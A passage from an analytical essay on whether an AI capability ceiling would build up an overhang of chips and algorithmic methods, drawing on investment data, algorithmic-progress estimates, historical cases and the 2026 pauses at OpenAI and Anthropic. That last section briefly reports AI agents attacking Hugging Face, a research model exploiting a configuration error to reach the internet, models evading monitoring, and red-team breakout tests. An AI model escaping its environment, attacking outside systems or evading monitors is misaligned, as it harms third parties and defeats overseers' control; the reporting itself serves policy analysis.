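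Finance is the weaker point. Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they took in during the third quarter, whereas in the same quarter of 2025 they took in $36.4 billion more than they spent. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying *Financial Times* reporting, adds that the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. S&P Global (2026) says an investment boom turns when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. A ceiling would lower the expected return just as companies were starting to depend on outside money.

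Spending might therefore stop growing or fall, but chips could still accumulate. Suppose the stock has been growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, so that the past year's purchases make up 60% of it. Suppose also that each dollar buys 49% more computing power every year and no chips wear out. The table shows the stock after a three-year ceiling and its effect on a software explosion, estimated with the AI Futures Project's rule.

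| Spending under the ceiling | Stock after three years (start = 1) | Orders of magnitude added | Speed-up of a software explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing on trend | 15.6 | 1.2 | 7 times |
| Stays flat | 5.2 | 0.7 | 3 times |
| Halves, then stays flat | 3.1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| Stays flat for a year, then stops | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 times |

If spending stays flat, the stock of chips still grows by more than half as many orders of magnitude as it would on trend, because a single recent year's purchases are so large compared with everything bought before. Even if spending halved, the stock, measured by computing power, would still triple. Investors would have to stop buying almost at once to prevent any accumulation. Analysts also expect flat spending without a ceiling. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is about $1.1 trillion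 in 2027 and much the same in each year to 2030.

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI slowed its training and Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, yet the four companies' combined spending plans for the year hardly changed. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald reports that the cause was late delivery of rented capacity. This is weak evidence that chips keep accumulating under a ceiling, because investors had little reason to expect a lasting one and most of the year's orders were presumably already in place. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless there is "some serious 'pacing'" of the AI market.

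### What factories and power stations allow

Investors can't always get the chips they want. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the main limits on production in 2025 were fast memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Newman cites a forecast that AI will take more than half of the world's output of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

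Newman uses "overhang" for the spare capacity that made the recent boom possible. Before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. By his account, this helped the world's AI computing capacity grow a thousandfold from the start of 2022. He says AI is commonly expected to be using most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing by 2030. After that, AI companies will be unable to keep growing at the present rate by taking over capacity from other products.

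These limits would slow accumulation with or without a ceiling, but a long-lasting ceiling would give suppliers time to finish new memory factories and power plants. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build, and that a very large power plant takes two to three.

The stock of chips would keep growing for a while after investors lost interest, because construction takes so long. Companies have already ordered much of what would arrive in the first two years of a ceiling. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year, though these also cover energy and other supplies. Meta's Hyperion data centre should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest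 data centre known today. Google expects servers to last about six years, so most chips bought before a three-year ceiling would still be working when it ended.

The same delays would hold developers back later if investment had collapsed. But Epoch AI expects lead times to slow the growth of a company's total compute before they slow the growth of its training runs. A developer can keep enlarging its runs for a year or two by giving them a bigger share of its chips.

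### Moving chips from customers to training

Many of the accumulated chips would be serving customers when the ceiling ended. Developers could move some of them to training, but they don't control them all. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies, which also sell it to others. Epoch AI notes that when customers use the two developers' models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the developer may be unable to reassign those chips to research. Other chips run the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media.

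Computing capacity can change hands quickly if the price is high enough. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. The deal also included part of Colossus 2 and was worth up to $15 billion a year. Once a ceiling is lifted, a developer that expected a large advantage from being first could outbid ordinary customers for capacity. But it would lose revenue on any chips it took from its own users, which would be a strong reason to move only some of them.

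A developer might not need many. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of the research computing budgets of OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments and other development work. The largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. If each performs 10^15 operations a second and training achieves 30% of that, the data centre could repeat the Grok 4 run in 13 days. In nine months it could complete a run of about 10^28 FLOP, 20 times as large. (Developers now disclose little about their training runs, so some recent ones may be larger than Grok 4's.)

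Location matters more for training than for serving customers. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, so a thousand small data centres are a poor substitute for a large one, although developers can divide some runs among several sites. If a ceiling lasted a long time and companies built data centres only to serve customers, they might choose smaller sites near users and chips better suited to running models than training them. Those chips would then be less useful for a sudden large training run than you would expect from their total computing power.

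Running AI systems as researchers, by contrast, is the same kind of work as serving customers. A developer with a model good enough to do research could run copies of it on customer-serving chips without rebuilding anything. Data centres designed for customers would therefore suit the AI research feedback loop well, and that loop is the more dangerous use of an overhang.

How many copies they could run depends on memory as well as arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the arithmetic performance most relevant to AI has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory) have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. On that evidence, the number of copies would grow more slowly than computing power. More recently, however, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity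 to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew 2.6 times. If that continues, estimates based on arithmetic performance alone will understate how many AI researchers could run on the chips that accumulate under a ceiling.

### The Institute for Progress proposal

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a version of pacing that would use far more chips to serve customers. It wants the government to prepare thresholds for severe risk from automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from the dangerous research to running models for customers, developing new applications, and making AI safer or society more resilient.

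IFP doesn't think the current level of automation justifies this. It asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write guidelines in advance, including plans for keeping AI companies commercially viable while they shift resources. It also wants Congress to make sure the country has enough electricity and can build data centres. One aim is to avoid a hasty ban on data centres, which would hold back useful applications along with AI research.

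IFP's plan would probably lead to one of the top two spending paths in the table above. Companies would keep their customers and gain capacity to serve them, so they would have the money and the motive to buy more chips. That would be good for the economy and make the policy easier for companies to accept, but it would also maximise the hardware they could switch back to AI research if the thresholds lapsed or a government stopped enforcing them. The safety research might make that switch less dangerous. IFP also allows progress under pacing to be much faster than it is today, in which case developers would use much of the new hardware as it arrived and the overhang would be smaller.

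### Limits on capability, training compute and chip production

A ceiling on capability discourages investment more than a ceiling on training compute does. If only training compute is limited, developers can keep improving their methods and selling better models. They also keep the chips they use for experiments, which the rule doesn't restrict. This gives investors more reason to keep funding data centres. A training-compute ceiling would therefore probably leave more chips, but fewer unused methods, than a capability ceiling would.

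A limit on chip production acts on the stock directly, whatever investors think, but it also restricts everyone who wants chips for other purposes. It would have to be strict to stop the stock from growing. If factories kept producing as much computing power each year as in the year before the limit, the stock in the example would still grow to 2.8 times its original size in three years, nearly as much as if spending had halved. To hold the stock constant, governments would have to allow only enough production to replace worn-out chips, and few would need replacing each year because chips last for years. Some proposed international agreements include such limits. Lifting a production limit would also have a more gradual effect than lifting the other rules if manufacturers had dismantled their factories or never built new ones, because developers would have to wait for new chips.

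## Whether algorithms keep improving while a ceiling holds

Even if factories stopped making AI chips, researchers could keep finding better ways to use existing ones. Under a ceiling on capability, the new methods add to the overhang, but under a ceiling on training compute, they raise capability unless a regulator keeps lowering the limit.

Better algorithms could sustain much of the usual progress under a ceiling on training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines the results of 38 tests into a single scale of capability. On that scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper estimates that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year if training compute had stayed constant. At that rate, progress under a ceiling would continue at a little over half its usual speed,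 and after two years the best model allowed under the ceiling would be about as far ahead of today's as GPT-5 was ahead of GPT-4.5. But the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the ceiling might hold back most of the progress or hardly any of it.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are one such leak. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to these models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, though they cost more to run. Developers began the switch in late 2024, and a ceiling on training compute at the time would probably not have prevented it.

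These figures describe a period without a ceiling. They carry over only if researchers would find new methods as fast under one.

### How much compute it takes to find a method

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. All 36 concern pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. For each one, Barnett added up the floating-point operations (FLOP) used by the experiments in the original paper, including models trained only for comparison. Where the paper gave enough detail, he also calculated how many operations per second the researchers' hardware could perform. The experiments for the transformer, the 2017 design behind almost all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

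Barnett then counted how many of the 36 methods would have been possible under various caps. Either a cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 in 2019 or a cap on hardware at eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow progress in methods.

Both caps are far stricter than a ceiling on the largest training runs. The most compute-intensive innovation on the list used 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would not have ruled out any of them.

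Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Eight of those nine are faster ways of doing the same calculation, such as dividing a model among many chips. Testing them takes plenty of hardware but no long training run, because the result is mathematically identical. They don't improve a model trained with a given number of FLOP, so they don't raise capabilities under a ceiling on training compute. They do let developers get more FLOP out of their chips, which matters once the ceiling is lifted.

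The count may make caps look too weak because Barnett could include only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the work of checking that a method still helps in larger models. It may also make caps look too strong, because researchers with less compute would waste less of it.

The number of operations used to develop each innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine innovations that used the fewest. All eight innovations from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2 did, so the stricter cap would have blocked them. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress, but they would still be only a tenth to a hundredth of the compute developers used to train leading models in 2025.

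### If compute for experiments runs short

Whitfill and colleagues, who modelled a slowdown in compute, start from the opposite assumption, that experiments are what limits progress. In their model, algorithmic efficiency A grows at the rate

dA/dt ∝ E^λ · A^(1 − β)

where E is the compute used for experiments. This is the growth equation for the AI research feedback loop with the AI researchers taken out, so the model rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. If E grows steadily, A ends up growing at λ/β times the rate of E. They cite an estimate of about 0.95 for that ratio at OpenAI, which would mean that methods improve almost as fast as compute for experiments grows.

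They first measured how much AI systems' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete, grow when only training compute increases. They then calculated how much of the actual growth extra compute could explain and attributed the rest to methods. They estimated that methods had improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37.

The projected delay in reaching a one-month time horizon, from 2029 to 2033, is for 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, the same slowdown delays that milestone by seven years. Neither projection is for a ceiling, under which compute for experiments could grow at any rate from zero to the trend rate.

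The equation can be applied to those cases too. Suppose methods have been improving 3.5-fold a year, λ/β is 0.95, and λ is 0.7, as in the AI Futures Project's estimate. If E stops growing, efficiency after t years is

A(t) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where g is the rate at which methods were improving when the ceiling began, about 1.25 a year in logarithmic terms.

| Compute for experiments under a three-year ceiling | Improvement in methods | Orders of magnitude |
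|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing on trend (about 3.7-fold a year) | 43 times | 1.6 |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year, like the stock of AI chips | 21 times | 1.3 |
| Stays at its starting level | 6 times | 0.8 |

In the bottom row, methods improve 2.4-fold in the first year but only 1.5-fold in the third. Freezing compute for experiments would therefore cut the accumulation of methods by about half over three years, and by more over a longer period. A ceiling that applies only to large training runs would not freeze experiment compute, and would free a few chips. Final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

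It matters a great deal whether researchers can make up for missing compute by thinking harder. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%. That result depends on how easily people and compute can replace each other, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

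### Cheap to discover, expensive to prove

Barnett found that many innovations need little compute, while Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress depends on compute alone. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett counted the experiments that introduced each method, while E in Whitfill and colleagues' model covers all the compute a company uses for experiments, including failures and tests of other people's ideas. For example, Barnett's list includes a way of training models to fill gaps in a text, which American researchers published in 2022. Two years later, DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to test it, more than the original researchers had used to develop it.

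Counting innovations also hides how much they differ in value. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain from 2012 to 2023, measured in orders of magnitude, to two changes. These were the move to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, a better way to divide training compute between a larger model and more data, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2022. By Barnett's figures, the Chinchilla paper used about 2,600 times as much compute as the transformer paper, because finding the rule required training models of many sizes. Under a cap at GPT-2's level, researchers could have invented the transformer but not found the Chinchilla rule.

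Both approaches predict that methods would keep improving under a ceiling on the largest training runs. If all AI compute were limited, Barnett would expect many new ideas to appear anyway, but the model predicts a marked slowdown. Both could be right if researchers kept publishing ideas but couldn't tell which would work in a large model. Barnett thinks caps would need support from other measures, and some proposed agreements would also ban this research.

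### Estimates that measure different things

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year. Several are close to 3-fold or 4-fold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of these. Their agreement is limited evidence for that rate because one comes from the compute needed for pre-training, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, and one comes from the falling price of running models.

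Ho and colleagues used the Llama models to separate the effects of methods and compute. Models in the same Llama family differ in size but share their training methods, so comparing them shows how much capability rises with compute alone. Any further gain in newer models must come from better methods or data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year. But the data are thin, and two of the three families imply a 4- or 5-fold yearly fall while the third implies a 20-fold one.

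The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Barnett also works. The post measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, which it calls catch-up progress. (This is different from the catch-up that may follow a ceiling.) For each level of an index of ten tests, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median level gave a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Allowing for other evidence, MIRI expects about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

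Matching a model is easier than surpassing it, because later developers know it can be done and can train on the stronger model's outputs. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. The author excluded them and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. The reader withdrew the objection but still thought the figures too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the kind of tests used and newer models do more reasoning on each question. Their forecasts for the following year were fairly close, with the author expecting a 20-fold fall and the reader about 13-fold.

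| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute needed, per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | not given |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Reaching a given time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues | Progress of the most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | Matching earlier models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
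| MIRI | Matching earlier models, 2023–2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing doubtful statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also says that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. This distinction hardly matters under a ceiling, because companies can collect and improve data while the ceiling holds.

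It matters more whether an estimate describes progress by the leading developers or by those catching up. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI, acknowledges that effective compute combines both kinds of progress in a single measure, although better methods may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they make new ones possible.

The size of the jump after a capability ceiling is lifted depends on what the leading developers could build. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold to 6-fold a year, three years of unused methods would add 1.6 to 2.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.2 from chips if investment stays on trend. Methods could therefore contribute more to the overhang than chips, unless a shortage of compute for experiments slowed algorithmic progress.

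Catch-up progress matters more for enforcement. Suppose the best legal model took 10^26 FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it falls 3.5-fold a year, then after three years about 3,000 H100s could train an equally capable model in a month. At MIRI's rate of 20-fold a year, 16 H100s would be enough. Nobody knows whether such a rate could last that long, but one of its causes would remain under a ceiling, since developers could still learn from the best legal models. A rule-breaker who wanted to exceed the ceiling would have no stronger model to copy, and so would have to rely on the slower kind of progress.

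### Whether the methods would work at once

The estimates in orders of magnitude assume that if a method doubles efficiency in a small model, it also does so in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on language models with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), tiny by current standards. They removed newer components, alone and together, and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference. The improvements made to transformers since 2017 helped about equally at every size tested. Developers could probably use improvements like these as soon as a ceiling ended.

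The transformer behaved differently, because its advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with training compute. It needed about 8 times less compute to reach modest accuracy and 29 times less to reach a more demanding level. The estimated advantage was about 77-fold at the training compute typical of notable models in 2017, and it is estimated to slightly more than double with every tenfold increase in compute.

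A method of this kind would make the overhang larger than anyone had measured. In the earlier example of a three-year freeze, a regulator who holds capability constant has to lower the permitted compute to 10^25 FLOP, while developers could afford 10^27. If researchers found another method whose advantage grew with scale like the transformer's, that advantage would be almost five times as large at 10^27 FLOP as in their tests at 10^25. The overhang would then grow from two orders of magnitude to about 2.7.

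But researchers might also overlook such a method. Gundlach and colleagues point out that it may look unimpressive in a small model, or even make the model worse, so limits on compute make the most valuable methods harder both to discover and to use. Developers would then find them only after the ceiling ended, and progress would come in several steps instead of a single jump. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for much of past progress, so missing one discovery of that size could greatly reduce what accumulates.

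These results extrapolate from experiments that started at about 10^16 FLOP to the 10^22 FLOP of typical notable models in 2023, so a small error in the measured trend would change the final figure considerably. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two designs' trends by 25% either way, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gains.

The first large training run after a ceiling is lifted could follow a scaling rule that works poorly for larger models, as the rule that Chinchilla replaced did. That earlier rule, published in 2020, was to use most of any extra compute to make models bigger. Researchers had derived it partly from models so small that details of the set-up distorted the results. It worked well enough at the sizes they had tested but wasted more compute as models grew, and by 2023 following it would have taken 3.7 times as much compute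 to get the same performance. A mistake of that size after a long ceiling would use up 0.6 orders of magnitude of the overhang until somebody corrected it. The loss would be noticeable if the overhang were two orders of magnitude, but minor if it were four.

Data could cause a similar loss. Under the Chinchilla rule, a training run with 100 times the compute needs about ten times as much data, so a dataset that developers had refined for smaller models would be too small. They might have to add lower-quality data.

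A long-lasting limit on compute could also change which methods researchers look for. Barnett thinks strict caps might turn them towards methods that take little compute to develop and work best in models that take little compute to train. Such methods would let capabilities rise faster under a ceiling on training compute, but developers would gain less from them when large training runs became legal again.

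## What happened when earlier restrictions were lifted

We could estimate well which chips and methods would accumulate under a ceiling and still not know how quickly developers would use them once it was lifted. No government has imposed a capability ceiling on AI and then lifted it. The nearest evidence comes from other technologies and from a few short pauses at AI companies in 2026.

### Heninger's survey of other technologies

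In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger published a survey of past cases at AI Impacts, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, and summarized the answer as "No."

Heninger imagined a worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that ends completely after five years. He defined overhang as the gap between capabilities under the ban and what they could be if the ban had never happened or no longer applied. In his sketch, capabilities shoot up after the ban until they reach the level they would have had without it. He looked for this full return to the earlier trend, which is a strict test. A tenfold jump in effective compute that left developers a year and a half behind their old path would fail it, although such a jump might still be dangerous.

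He searched two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced. An earlier AI Impacts project on sudden jumps in technology has 21 case studies, which mostly track the best performance achieved to date. He looked at several hundred graphs, and when one had the right shape, he checked the cause. He counted a case only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, caused the pause, and if better inputs drove the growth that followed. An input is something the technology depends on, as cars depend on engines and AI depends on chips. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

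The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Drivers set a new record in 1947 but made no significant progress until 1963. Engines kept improving, but the armed forces had first claim on the new jet engines, and private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first took the record in 1963, and speeds then rose extremely fast for two years. They didn't quite reach the old trend, and another pause followed.

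Even with the land speed record, about five years passed between jet engines becoming widely available and the first record set by a jet-powered car. Heninger points out that the record had little economic or military value, and that even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. If the record had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car sooner, and progress might have been smoother. AI developers would have far more money and stronger reasons to hurry.

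Two other technologies progressed in roughly the pattern expected when a restriction is lifted, though no outside restriction was involved in either case. The capacity of optical cables stopped growing for a time and then returned quickly to its trend, because one new generation of cable needed three design changes to work together. Particle accelerators improved in waves as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another.

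Prohibition banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933. American industry became much more efficient during those years, and producers abroad kept making alcohol, so the cost of making it might have dropped sharply once it was legal again. Heninger could find no comparable cost figures from before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which gives no sign of a sharp fall in cost, but the Depression could have reduced drinking too.

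One reader thought it would have been fairer to say that one case barely matched than to answer "No." Heninger told another doubtful reader that he had left out hundreds of graphs that looked nothing like overhang. But governments have never paused most technologies, so most of those graphs can't show what follows a pause. To judge the risk for AI, we need to know how often progress jumped after a pause that had an outside cause and during which an important input kept improving. Heninger doesn't count such pauses. He describes only two in any detail, the land speed record and Prohibition, and one of them ended in a jump.

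### Why overhang might be rare

Heninger offers three explanations, which he calls speculative. One is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. A conference the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. Heninger also cites research on narrowly decided American state referendums. It found that about 40% of the resulting policies were still in force a century later, though about 60% had ended within a few decades.

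If this explanation is right, overhang is rare because bans seldom end. The survey then provides little evidence about how dangerous overhang is when a ban does end, and no reassurance about a ceiling that somebody breaks.

Another explanation is that new technologies depend on hype. Investors and students take a ban as a sign that a field has no future. Money might return quickly when the ban ends, but skilled people would take longer. A third explanation is that a ban reduces demand for a technology's inputs. Racing cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so a pause in record attempts did not slow engine development, whereas AI is a large part of the market for advanced chips. This difference is real but smaller than it seems, because AI companies under a ceiling could still buy chips to serve their customers.

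Heninger also considers what people expect from lifting restrictions on nuclear power. Reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope that construction costs would fall tenfold, to their 1960s level. A return to the old trend line would instead make reactors about a million times cheaper than today, which nobody predicts. Heninger admits that this is a weak argument against overhang, because the trend would probably have ended long ago anyway.

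One reader thought nuclear power was an example of overhang. Engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that mostly remain unbuilt, but the workforce, mines and factories needed to build them never developed. The reader expected growth after deregulation to be slow while the industry rebuilt itself, then faster. Doubters expect roughly the same of AI after a long ceiling, but both are still predictions.

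### Whether AI is a special case

The main objection to drawing lessons from the survey is that AI may depend more on its inputs than other technologies do. A reader commenting at AI Impacts expects many technologies not to develop an overhang under a ban, because they are limited by research on the technology itself, which the ban stops. AI may instead be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whatever happens to the largest models.

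The land speed record fits this objection. A car's speed depends heavily on its engine, and engines had improved enormously by the time drivers could buy jets. But one case doesn't establish a pattern, and the objection is only partly true of AI. AI also advances through better methods, which depend on research into AI itself, and a ban might prevent some of that research.

Another reader argued that overhang is a normal part of how technology develops. The steam engine, for example, was a toy in the ancient world and became practical only after centuries of progress in metalworking, mathematics and physics. On this view, a technology's other ingredients improve until somebody removes the last obstacle, and then progress is rapid for a while. Its graph looks like a series of S-curves, each rising slowly, then fast, then slowly again. Heninger replied that stacked S-curves can look like a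 pause followed by catch-up but have a different cause, and that his survey was about pauses caused by regulation.

S-curves can't tell us whether progress would catch up after a ban. One reader accepted the distinction between legal and technical obstacles but saw no reason why growth after an obstacle disappears should depend on it. That seems correct about speed. Optical cables show that a technology can return to its old trend quickly, so a fast catch-up is possible. Another reader made a similar point about AI, where new hardware has repeatedly let researchers beat the best existing results just by trying methods that had been too expensive before.

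None of the historical cases can test the feedback loop in which AI systems help develop their successors, because technologies such as faster planes don't design the next generation. If AI systems trained after a ceiling is lifted could do most of the research on their successors, past technologies would be a poor guide to how fast progress could go.

### Warships between the wars

One reader suggested studying important patents, because the price of an input often falls when its patent expires, and the expiry date is known. Patents would provide a larger sample than bans. But companies can prepare for an expiry date years in advance, so the results would apply best to ceilings with a fixed end date.

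Another reader suggested the naval treaties that followed the First World War, which more closely resemble a ceiling on AI. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 almost stopped battleship construction and limited the size and armament of new ships. Aircraft improved greatly while it was in force, which made aircraft carriers far more useful. The limits ended in 1936. By the reader's count, the United States entered the Second World War with seven full-size carriers and one small escort carrier, and its carrier strength in 1945 was about eight times as great, counting each escort carrier as 30% of a full-size one.

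Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the US navy and perhaps for Italy's, but not for any other great power. A naval-history blogger known as Bean then persuaded him that the data were unreliable, because they mixed warships with support vessels and active ships with reserves, and some figures seemed wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger found no dataset for the period that was accurate even to within a factor of two.

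Better data might not settle this, because the war would have caused a building boom anyway. Bean doubts that the United States would have had more than 30 full-size carriers in 1945 without both the treaties and the war. Heninger adds that the size of an industrial country's navy depends mostly on the international situation. The navies' behavior while the limits held may be more useful for thinking about AI. The Americans got better performance out of ships of the permitted weight, the British used a loophole, the Italians misreported their ships' weight, and the Japanese left the treaty. Weight was a proxy for fighting power, as training compute is for capability. American designers used their improvements under the limit instead of saving them up, and AI developers could likewise use better methods under a ceiling on training compute.

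### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company did not restart its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August and still had some smaller experimental runs on hold on 1 September. The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI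 resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that the company suspended some higher-risk training exercises for several weeks while it built a system to avoid rewarding models for evading monitoring. Most of the exercises had resumed by the end of August, and the rest were waiting for human review or further changes. Anthropic has since postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and that delay is still in effect.

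OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July the company shut down a service its training depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. A later restriction had a very different effect. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, and confined it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of graphics processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the processors covered by the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

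OpenAI therefore moved most of the freed chips to other research within a week. This supports the premise that developers can reassign chips quickly, at least when the work is similar and they already control the chips. It also shows that a rule covering only the most advanced model may do little to slow a company's other research, which could produce methods for that model's successors.

Nobody appears to have measured whether progress sped up after any of these pauses. The number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but it had been rising all year as researchers used more coding agents and the company acquired more chips, so the record may not reflect catch-up.

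As with recombinant DNA, work resumed after the pauses under stricter rules, and following them continues to take extra compute. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it checks. If all of OpenAI's training activity were monitored this way, the extra compute would cancel about six weeks of growth at fivefold a year, three times the length of the July pause.

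### Why these pauses prove little

The pauses were too short for much effective compute to accumulate. The table shows how much could have accumulated if all use of new chips and methods had stopped and potential had grown 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example. The hold on OpenAI's largest run is counted from 20 July, when the company shut down the training service.

| Pause | Length | Largest possible overhang |
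|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 9% |
| OpenAI, after the July attack | 2 weeks | 11% |
| OpenAI's largest run | 5½ weeks | 34% |
| Anthropic, November to January | at least 6 weeks | 37% |

The true figures must be smaller, because both companies kept doing other research. Even 37% is far less than the thousandfold overhang a three-year ceiling might leave, and it would be hard to detect because estimates of how fast methods improve in a year differ several-fold.

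A pause at one company also leaves its rivals free to continue. If the company improves quickly afterward, it may be copying what rivals did during the pause, which wouldn't be possible after a ceiling that covered everyone. If it falls behind, it may be because customers and staff went elsewhere. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months by holding back its model Mythos from February to June. That is evidence of how much of its lead a company can lose by waiting, but not of whether Anthropic's own research could later make up the time.

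Everyone also expected these pauses to end soon. Investors had no reason to cancel data centres, and engineers had no reason to change careers, so the pauses can't test the claim that a long ceiling would leave developers short of chips and skilled people. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) also reports that OpenAI used the pauses to make its training environments more secure, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and compliance work during its current delay. If a model arrived late, this work might have contributed as much as the pause did.

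Anthropic's current delay may not be a better test, even though the company has named the months in which training would have begun and is now due to begin. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, as *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, and can't check when training starts. If the next model arrived six weeks late, that would fit the view that progress merely resumes after a pause. If it arrived on time, Anthropic might have caught up, or it might only have planned for delays, since outsiders don't know how much slack the schedule contained. Amodei expects something in between, because smaller experiments are continuing and will make up for some of the lost time.

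## Whether faster progress after a pause raises or lowers the danger

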